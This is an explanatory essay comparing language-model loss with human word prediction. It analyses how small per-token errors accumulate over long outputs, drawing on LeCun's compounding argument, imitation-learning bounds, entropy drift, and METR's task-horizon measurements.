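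Reading times provide some evidence of how well people predict words, because people read predictable words faster even when they aren't asked to guess. If the brain predicted as well as a strong model, models' probabilities should match reading times better as the models improve. This was true of early models, but *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that studies since about 2022 have found the opposite. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024) found that GPT-2 small matched reading times much better than either simple n-gram models or the larger GPT-J and GPT-3. Reading speed depends on more than prediction, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that people's automatic predictions are also less accurate than a large model's.

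Oh and Linzen think models predict the next token better than people because they have read more and remember it better. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore likely to know that "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" continues with "Tupelo", which many readers never learned or have forgotten. Models also have nearly perfect recall of the text in their context. When a passage repeats, they can give its words probabilities close to 1, but people can't predict them nearly as well.

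The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational, and Oh and Linzen call it preliminary. If they are right, much of the models' advantage over people comes from knowing rare facts and recalling details from the context, neither of which requires a model to reason better than a person. The same two abilities would also account for some of the differences in loss between models.

### Why good writers can be poor predictors

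People write more coherently than GPT-2 but predict text worse. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to know all the plausible ones and how often each occurs. Prediction also benefits from knowledge that doesn't affect whether writing makes sense, such as how often web pages mention Ohio.

Suppose ten words fit equally well at some point in a text, and people use them equally often. The table compares a writer who strongly prefers one of the ten with a predictor that puts 1% of its probability on nonsense and spreads the rest evenly over the ten.

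| | Probability of suitable words | Probability of nonsense | Mean loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 91% for one word, 1% for each of the others | 0% | 4.15 |
| Predictor | 9.9% for each word | 1% | 2.31 |

The lowest possible loss is 2.30, so the predictor is almost perfect by this measure. But if both choose words according to their own probabilities, the predictor produces nonsense once in every hundred words, while the writer never does. The writer's loss is high because other people usually choose one of the nine words the writer neglects.

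One participant in the online discussion thought people would win if the test were to write whole articles, because a person's article would resemble a real one, while a model at that time would eventually write something no person would. Another participant replied that people would then win by definition, because a real article is one that a person wrote. Even so, writing one typical article doesn't require knowing what everybody else would write.

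Loss therefore can't rank the abilities of predictors as different as people and language models. This is consistent with the shared curves, which describe models trained on the same text. A person can follow a difficult argument without having learned the word frequencies and obscure names that a model learns by the time it reaches the same loss.

### Where the older human baselines came from

Before these experiments, people often quoted a human perplexity of 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3, which seemed to show that humans were still well ahead. Steve Omohundro made this comparison in a 2020 presentation. The 12 came from *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017), a study in which nobody predicted any words.

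People rated sentences from "clearly inhuman" to "clearly human". The researchers fitted a cubic curve to the ratings and perplexities of several language models, the best of which was a small recurrent network. They then extended the curve far beyond those models to estimate the perplexity that would go with human writing. A cubic curve can go almost anywhere outside the data used to fit it. The method also assumes that good writing and good prediction go together, which the later experiments call into question. The two perplexities were also for different collections of text.

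Another estimate, which OpenAI gave without citing a source, puts human perplexity at 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. LAMBADA includes only passages whose last word two people had independently guessed correctly, so people were bound to do well on it.

In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern used these figures to guess that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's. He then extrapolated, "irresponsibly" in his words, that matching people would take 2.2 million times as much computation as GPT-3 used. But in the guessing game, GPT-3 already chose the right token almost twice as often as people did.

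His central figure, 0.7 bits per character for people, is also an informal estimate. It draws on Claude Shannon's 1951 experiment, in which people guessed a text one character at a time. Shannon used their guesses to calculate that the entropy of English was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. These are limits on the loss of an ideal predictor, so the 0.6 isn't a score that any person achieved. Gwern later explained that he had rounded down from Shannon's range and other published estimates because he thought such experiments underestimate people. For instance, they use a narrow range of formal writing and give people little training.

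Those concerns are reasonable, but they don't establish that 0.7 is the right correction. At 4.5 characters per token, roughly the average for OpenWebText, Shannon's range corresponds to a perplexity of 6.5 to 58, which would include both small models and very strong ones.

### What human-level loss would show

Gwern argued that if a model could predict every string as well as you can, it would be hard to deny that the model understood everything. The argument is much less convincing if the model only matches you on average. Suppose a model's loss is 1 nat lower than a person's on the 10% of tokens that depend on names and formatting, 2 nats higher on the 1% that depend on following an argument, and the same on the rest. Its mean loss is 0.08 nats lower than the person's, yet it is much worse at following arguments.

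Models' losses have probably fallen below 0.7 bits per character. The five open base models tested on web pages from August 2026 had losses of 0.48 to 0.57 bits per byte, which is roughly the same as bits per character. Web pages contain more repetitive text than the book Shannon used, so this isn't a direct comparison. Whatever the human average is, a model that reaches it on ordinary web text doesn't necessarily match people at reasoning or writing.

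Current models surpass people at some difficult tasks, but not all. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that AI agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results.

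Human-level loss could still be a useful milestone on selected tokens. If people reliably predicted the last line of a proof or the consequence of an event in a story better than a model did, the model's loss on those tokens would be reducible. People would also need enough time to think in such a test, and the guessing games did not encourage them to take it.

### Small differences between people

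*Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a blog post, notes that human brains vary in size by less than a factor of two. If brains followed scaling laws like those for language models, this variation in size should hardly matter. Under the 2022 scaling law, doubling Chinchilla's parameters would lower its loss by only 0.017 nats, which corresponds to about two points on MMLU at the average slope between Gopher and Chinchilla. Yet some people make scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

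The post considers four explanations:

- Close to the floor, each small reduction in loss may make many more tasks solvable, so people with nearly equal losses could have very different abilities.
- The differences between people may really be small. They look large because intelligence tests leave out the many tasks that almost everyone can do and those that nobody can.
- People may differ because of harmful mutations, which could make signals in the brain noisier without changing its size. Noise would do most damage to thinking that takes many steps.
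- Brains may be wired differently, so that some gain more from the same number of neurons.

Only the first explanation supports the idea that tiny differences in loss hide large differences in ability. Under the third and fourth, people's losses could differ a lot, and brain size would predict them poorly. The post favours a mixture of the first and third, with a small contribution from the second.

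Replies to the post give further reasons to doubt the comparison. Researchers can train two models that differ only in size, but two people with different brain sizes also differ in general health and brain development. People also choose much of their own training data. A child who spends every spare moment thinking about numbers gets far more practice at mathematics than a classmate with the same brain size.

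The guessing game provides almost no evidence either way. The seven most practised players scored between 26% and 32%. Each made about 500 guesses, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance could explain most of that spread. The players were also too few and too unusual to show how prediction varies in the population. To test the argument, researchers would have to estimate each person's loss on the same text, including passages that require reasoning, and compare it with that person's test scores. The comparison game would need many more answers from each player, because even pooling everyone's judgments produced only a rough estimate for people as a whole.

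## How small per-token errors add up over a long output

Loss is an average over tokens, but people judge an essay, a proof or a program as a whole. A difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up over a long text. How much the total matters depends on whether the differences come from mistakes and whether the model can recover from them.

### From one token to a whole text

A language model gives a text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each based on the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the KL divergence of a whole text of T tokens is a sum of T terms:

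KL(P‖Q) = Σ E[log p(y_t | earlier tokens) − log q(y_t | earlier tokens)]

Let P be the true probability of a whole text and Q the probability the model gives it. The KL divergence between them is the average of log(P/Q) over texts that people wrote. It equals the number of tokens, T, times the mean reducible loss per token. At 0.05 nats per token, it reaches 50 nats after 1,000 tokens.

After ten tokens, the true probability of a human text is typically 1.6 times the probability the model assigns it, which is weak evidence about whether a human or the model wrote it. After 1,000 tokens, the factor is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. A judge who knew both sets of probabilities would almost never mistake a human text of that length for the model's.

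That doesn't mean the model's own texts contain mistakes. The table compares two hypothetical models that face the same kind of choice at every token.

| Choice at every token | People's probabilities | Model's probabilities | KL per token, nats | Chance of 1,000 tokens without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good words | 50% and 50% | 65% and 35% | 0.047 | 100% |
| One correct word | 100% | 95% | 0.051 | Practically zero |

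Two models can each have a sequence-level KL divergence from human text of about 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, even though one only overuses some synonyms and the other almost never finishes without an error. If only one text is correct, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model writes it. If many texts are acceptable, the divergence also includes harmless differences in style, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails.

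*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies a general inequality to generated text. If each text gets a quality score between 0 and 1, the average score of a model's texts differs from that of people's texts by at most √(2 · KL). At 50 nats this limit is 10, which is useless because the scores can't differ by more than 1. At 0.05 nats per token, the limit stops being informative after ten tokens, and a tighter version of the inequality stops being informative after 40.

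### How step accuracy limits length

Suppose a task takes H steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives the horizon length, the number of steps at which success falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy p | Loss per step, nats | 50% horizon, steps | 90% horizon, steps |
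|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

The second column assumes that each step is a single token with one right answer, so its loss is −ln(p). Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss on each step by only 0.009 nats but makes the horizon ten times as long. If such steps make up one token in 100, the mean loss falls by just 0.00009 nats, so in this case a tiny difference in loss hides a large difference in ability.

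The table also assumes that the model samples from its own probabilities. If it always chooses the most probable token instead, a probability of 0.51 for the right token is enough to get the step right, so step accuracy no longer follows directly from loss.

### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, uses the same formula to argue against autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time. If e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller, but he thinks only a non-autoregressive model could avoid the problem.

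LeCun's slides from a seminar at New York University include the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. In a talk described by Brown University (2026), he still treated language models as essentially a dead end, though mainly because he thinks AI needs to learn from images, video and other data as well as text.

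In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. The formula also assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong.

#### Equal risk at every token

If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% risk of ruining the answer, the chance of success is about 0.004%. If only ten of the tokens can ruin it, each with a 1% risk, the chance of success is about 90%.

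A long output is more likely to be right if most of its tokens can't ruin the answer, and experiments on decision points in reasoning also suggest that most can't. If every token in a 1,000-token output has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, the average risk per token is 1%. If only ten tokens can ruin it, each with the same 1% chance, the average is 0.01%. The improvement comes from this lower average rather than from concentrating the risk, since ten tokens could produce an average of 1% only if the model got all of them wrong. Estimating e, the average chance that a token ruins the answer, from all the tokens on which a model differs from people therefore gives a value that is far too high.

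Length also matters less than the formula implies, because a wordier explanation of the same ten steps adds no decisive tokens. But if a task has 100 decisive tokens instead of ten, the chance of success falls from 90% to 37% at the same 1% risk of error per decisive token.

#### Independence

Let e_t be the risk of a mistake at token t, given that the answer is correct so far. The chance that an n-token answer is fully correct is exactly (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_n), whether or not the errors are independent. Replacing these separate risks with a single average can introduce error.

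Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of its problems but has a 2% chance of making one at each token on the other half. Its average risk is 1% per token, yet it answers 50% of problems correctly whether the answers are 1,000 or 10,000 tokens long. When mistakes are concentrated in problems that are too hard for the model, more of its answers are completely correct than if every problem carried the same average risk.

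#### No recovery

Suppose that at each step a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and a model on the wrong track notices and repairs its mistake with probability r. Over a long solution, the chance of being on the right track settles at

r / (r + e)

If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token (e) and a 10% chance of recovering at each token after an error (r), the probability that it is on track settles at 91%, however long the solution. If r is only 0.1%, the probability settles at 9%. With no recovery, it falls toward zero as the solution gets longer, as LeCun predicts.

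Models that write out their reasoning sometimes reject an earlier answer and find the right one. A participant in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* cites this as proof that the probability of error can fall as an answer gets longer. The example refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it doesn't show how large r is. Recovery also requires a mistake that the model can detect and undo, which is possible with a bad line of algebra but not with a sent email.

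*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* relates the build-up of errors to how output tokens depend on each other. The accumulated error has an upper bound if tokens depend mainly on nearby tokens, and a lower bound if they depend on tokens throughout the text. The paper's example of short-range dependence is code and its example of long-range dependence is creative writing, although a program can fail because of a function defined hundreds of lines earlier. The theory also shows that a verifier can limit the error by checking and correcting the output at intervals, but this result assumes a verifier that never makes mistakes.

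### What imitation learning theory adds

Robotics engineers met this problem in imitation learning, where a system learns a task by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system to predict the expert's actions from recordings. Pretraining does the same with human writers as the experts. Recordings of good drivers rarely show a car halfway off the road, so one small mistake can put a car trained on them in a situation where it makes larger ones.

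Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate a bound on this effect that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose the learner makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps when it is in situations the expert would reach, and never recovers. A mistake at the first step spoils all H steps, a mistake at the second spoils H − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most

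ε · [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] ≈ εH²/2

With ε at 0.1%, that is about 5 steps out of 100, or 20 out of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the damage. Ross and Bagnell found a three-state problem in which the damage does grow quadratically.

The damage can grow linearly if the expert also shows the learner what to do in the situations that the learner's mistakes create. It is then proportional to μH, where μ is the most damage a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If mistakes are easy to recover from, μ is small.

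#### When training on log loss avoids the problem

Foster and colleagues show that training on the cross-entropy loss can avoid quadratic growth even without an expert's help. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the model's average total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate models, n is the number of recorded sequences and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The length H does not appear.

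The proof compares whole sequences. The model and the expert pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is in control. The expert's recordings are therefore a fair test of how the model will behave on its own.

Longer sequences contain more tokens to train on, and under the theorem's conditions the error per token falls enough to offset the extra length. This is consistent with the chain rule, since if two outputs have the same loss per token, the longer one still accumulates more KL divergence.

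The result depends on several conditions:

- The total reward must not grow with length. A reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for an incorrect one satisfies this, but a reward at every step does not.
- The model must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does.
- One of the candidate models must match the expert exactly.
- The expert must be predictable. Human writers aren't, and for unpredictable experts the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If there is also a reward at every step, the number of recordings needed can again grow as H².

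Longer tasks did not increase the shortfall in experiments with a simulated walking robot, and they slightly reduced it in an Atari game. Simplified tests with language models gave similar but less clear results.

#### When no available model is exactly right

Real language models almost certainly fail the third condition, because no network of limited size can reproduce the probabilities of all human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied this case. They measured the difference between the true distribution of whole texts and a model's by the squared Hellinger distance,

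D² = Σ (√P − √Q)²

which is zero if the two agree. If each text gets a quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below that of the true distribution.

Suppose the best available model has a D² of ε². Rohatgi and colleagues constructed cases in which next-token training selects a different model, whose D² is proportional to ε²H until it reaches a constant. If ε² is 0.0001 and H is 1,000 tokens, the possible drop in quality, ignoring constants, is 1% for the best model and about 32% for the selected one. In these cases, the model with the lowest loss writes worse long texts than a model with a higher loss.

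Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any training method that adds up separate losses for each token has this problem. Another method avoids it but takes an impractical amount of computation. These proofs support LeCun's concern better than his formula does. They show that errors can compound even when a good model exists, but not that errors do compound in any particular language model.

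### Text that drifts as it gets longer

If a model's probabilities are right, its own text should be as unpredictable to it as human text is. Braverman and colleagues tested this by comparing models' loss on human text with the entropy of the text they generated. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text, but its long outputs had an entropy equivalent to a perplexity of 61.2, a difference of 0.95 nats per token. Three other models had differences of 0.21 to 0.51 nats. The entropy rose as the generated text got longer.

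A low loss can hide errors that add up over a long output. In an extreme example, a model writes exactly as people do, except that at each word it has a small chance of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the model's loss on human text is only about 0.001 nats above the lowest possible loss, because people never make the switch. But 63% of the 1,000-word texts the model writes end in nonsense.

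#### The correction and its cost

Braverman and colleagues proved that a correction exists. It raises the model's probability for each whole text to the power 1 + α, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and uses the α that gives the lowest loss on human text. The slope of the loss with respect to α is the difference between how unpredictable human text and the corrected model's text are to the original model. At the lowest loss this slope is zero, so the two kinds of text are equally unpredictable to the original model. The correction can't raise the loss, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

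The theorem also guarantees a minimum improvement in loss. For GPT-2, with a drift of 0.95 nats and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this minimum is roughly 0.004 nats per token. The actual improvement could be larger, but the guarantee illustrates how a correction that lowers the loss very little could remove a large fault in long texts.

Nobody can compute the exact correction, because rescaling requires summing over every possible text. A practical version adjusts the probability of each candidate word according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. With an older kind of recurrent network, this adjustment lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points.

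#### Whether larger models drift less

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On average, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the drift by only about 11% on articles and stories, but by about half on programs. Newer families improved faster, with the same increase reducing the drift on ordinary text by roughly a quarter.

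One explanation for the difference is how often models generate something rare. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^−α, and a model goes off course whenever it generates an item that it saw only once in training. With m training examples, the chance of this at each step is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so more data hardly helps, because it also contains new rare items. For code, α is about 1.5, and ten times as much data cuts the chance by about 54%. The measured trends roughly match this, but they come from only three collections of text, and the developers of most of the models haven't published their training data.

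Users rarely see this drift because developers suppress it by making models avoid improbable tokens or by post-training them to follow instructions. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the sampling temperature, which favours probable tokens, and instruction tuning both reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text. The largest instruction-tuned models even had too little entropy. Long outputs can therefore become more coherent while the loss gets worse. Cao and colleagues proved that a correction based on the entropy of the whole remaining text could avoid this trade-off, but the correction is impractical.

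A model can write a long, stable text that is wrong from its first line, so the absence of drift doesn't show that a model can complete a long task.

### How long a model can pass for a person

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) use the sum of per-token errors to estimate how much training would be enough for human-level performance. They argue that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a person's over the length of a task, the model must be at least as competent as the person at that task. For example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognize that a chess player is a model, most games will end before then, so the model probably plays at about grandmaster level.

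Their ideal judge knows both distributions and starts with even odds. Each token of human text provides D nats of evidence on average, where D is the reducible loss. If the judge stops at confidence γ, the average number of tokens needed is approximately

k = S · (2γ − 1) · ln[γ/(1 − γ)] / D

S is 1 for the ideal judge and larger for a human judge, because people miss much of the evidence. The table gives k at 90% confidence.

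| Reducible loss D, nats per token | Ideal judge, tokens | Judge 50 times slower, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (Chinchilla, printed constants) | 7 | 350 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 176 | 8,800 |
| 0.001 | 1,758 | 88,000 |

Halving the reducible loss doubles the time a model can last in a Turing test, as *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out. Under the 2022 scaling law as printed, halving it takes about 90 times as much computation. On this view, a model can match people without reaching the irreducible loss, which would take infinite computation. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett puts human-level performance some small distance above the irreducible loss.

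The result is meant as an upper limit on the training required, since a model can be better than people at Go and still play in a recognisably different way. The method also avoids the objection from the guessing games that people predict tokens badly, because it depends on how well they recognise a model's writing, which is a different skill.

#### Objections

The method depends on two numbers that nobody had measured, so Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI. The middle 70% of the distribution ran from about 10 to 289 for S, and from about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens for the length at which AI would transform the economy. Their forecast initially gave some probability to amounts of computation that developers had already used. They called the forecast highly speculative, and Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* warns that its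 outputs are not the authors' overall views.

S may not be constant. Suppose a model writes like a person except that 1% of its words are obvious nonsense. Its reducible loss is 0.01 nats, so by the table a judge with an S of 50 would need 8,800 tokens. But any reader would notice the first nonsense word, which would come after about 100 words on average. The formula for k uses KL(p‖q), the evidence in human text, but a judge reading the model's text collects KL(q‖p), which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed testing whether S is constant by asking volunteers to read a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it.

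The calculation also depends on knowing the irreducible loss accurately. The 2024 refit lowers the estimate of Chinchilla's reducible loss to 0.16 nats, which raises the number of tokens an ideal judge needs from 7 to 11. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reducible loss could be anywhere from zero to 0.35 nats, so the judge could need as few as 5 tokens, with no upper limit.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, identifies a further assumption, that a model indistinguishable from an expert has the expert's ability. This is plausible for programming, because a judge can run the program to check that it works. It is less convincing for scientific research, because an important paper goes beyond earlier ones, and a model could imitate the typical paper without being able to make a discovery. Barnett replies that the method estimates how hard it is to train a model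 to think reliably over a long text, and that models already produce original work, such as poems.

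## What experiments on long tasks show about accumulating errors

How far a model gets through a long task depends on how often it makes mistakes at each step and whether it recovers from them, and experiments can measure both. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and they argued that performance on multi-step arithmetic and logic puzzles would decay quickly as the problems grew. But a model can get a product wrong because it doesn't know the method, because it plans the steps badly, or because it makes a mistake while carrying out steps it knows.

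### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that tests execution separately from knowledge and planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it sees one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If the total is 57 and "cable" has the value −32, the right answer is 25. Any failure is one of execution, because the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires and the sequence of words is the plan.

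One experiment tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its 100 sequences. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would lead to mistakes in half the sequences by turn 15, while at 99% it would take 69 turns.

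Larger models lasted for more steps, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, though no model family had more than four sizes to compare. On the first step alone, there was almost no difference between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models.

Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers, and at adding two numbers, when each was the whole task. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It fell faster when they also had to look up each number, so the difficulty seems to be keeping track of a changing total while doing something else.

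### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The constant-risk formula assumes that the model is equally likely to fail at every step, but its accuracy on single turns fell as the sequences went on. This could have happened because the conversation grew longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that earlier mistakes were not counted again.

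When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect, so length alone matters less for large models. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 also fell in the large models, and more wrong answers lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

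LeCun's argument assumes that errors are independent, but self-conditioning makes a model more likely to err after it has already made mistakes, which makes long outputs worse. Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B lasted only 15 turns, because the study's horizon ends at the first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes of its own to imitate. It matters for tasks where a model can still succeed after a mistake, because it makes the model less reliable when it needs to recover.

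Agents, models that act through tools over many steps, seem to have a similar problem. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgments are subjective, and an agent might instead repeat a failed search because it cannot come up with a better one.

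### What reasoning before answering changes

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning to do this well. When the researchers turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The second is that the conversation left out the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. Asking an ordinary Gemma3 model to think step by step did not remove the effect.

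Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. In another experiment, the models received many words at once, each standing for a number, and had to give the sum. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add even four numbers this way, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could add more than 100.

The table shows the longest lists that four other reasoning models could add in 2025 with at least 80% success. The last two columns are calculated from the constant-risk formula, which gives a step accuracy of 0.8^(1/K) for a list of K numbers. The calculation assumes that each addition is a single prediction with one right answer.

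| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied step accuracy | Implied loss per step, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% | 0.0001 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% | 0.0005 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% | 0.0006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% | 0.0019 |

GPT-5 could add a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, which corresponds to a difference in accuracy of less than 0.2 percentage points per step, or 0.0018 nats. If the formula is roughly right, a tiny difference per step clearly produced a large difference in ability. However, the step accuracies come from the formula, and Sinha and colleagues did not measure them separately. They also leave out any mistakes that a model caught in its own reasoning, so they don't give its raw error rate.

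The researchers tested these models on only 20 to 50 lists at each length because of the cost. With 20 lists, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 could easily be due to chance, but GPT-5's fivefold lead over both is much too large for chance to explain.

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with matrix multiplication because a neural network could in principle add a whole list in parallel, a shortcut that matrix multiplication probably doesn't allow. The models could not multiply even two 2×2 matrices from the dictionary without reasoning, but they could multiply substantially more with it. A majority vote among several quick answers helped Gemma3-12B only slightly, even when the answers together used as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning. The benefit of reasoning therefore comes from working in sequence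 and not just from more computation.

### Checks, tools and repairs

Suppose a model makes a mistake on a fraction e of steps, and a check catches and repairs a fraction c of those mistakes before they do harm. The error rate falls to e(1 − c), so the horizon becomes about 1/(1 − c) times as long. For example, a check that repairs 90% of mistakes makes the horizon about ten times as long.

Models are not necessarily good at making this check themselves. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total in every turn and correct it if necessary, the Gemma3 models improved at first. But the checking used up the space available for the conversation, and their accuracy collapsed sooner than it had without the checks. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked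 better, but only because the next total depends on no earlier total except the last one. The same method would fail on tasks where an early detail matters later.

An outside tool can be a better check because it doesn't share the model's weaknesses. A calculator would do all the additions in this task correctly, and a test suite reports a broken function even if the model missed the problem. The model still has to call the right tool and interpret the result, so some risk remains at each step. Tools also can't check some things, such as whether a research question was worth asking.

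Software agents can run their code, read the error messages and try again. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growing length of the tasks agents can complete mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. This is evidence that recovering from errors matters in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from recovery.

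### Testing constant risk on software tasks

METR measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and α and β are constants fitted to each model. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p equals 0.5. In METR's first paper, o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

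Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals the 50% horizon. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer constant.

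Constant risk also predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. For Claude Opus 4.5, a later model discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), they were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, a ratio of 0.09. If risk were constant, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

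Changing the slope β lets METR's formula fit either ratio. At a ratio of 0.25, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, while at 0.09 it lowers them by only a third. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant-risk agent with the same 50% horizon would.

#### Why variation between tasks flattens the curve

A ratio this low can appear even when risk is constant within every task, as long as some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Suppose that tasks of every length come in three equally common kinds, on which an agent has half-lives of 20 minutes, 5 hours and 50 hours. Its average success rate falls below 80% for tasks longer than 23 minutes, mostly because of failures on the riskiest kind. The average stays above 50% for tasks of up to about 4 hours 14 minutes, because the agent still often succeeds on the other two kinds.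 The ratio of these two lengths is again 0.09.

Repeated attempts show that a model's chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin flip, six attempts would have given the same result on only 3% of tasks.

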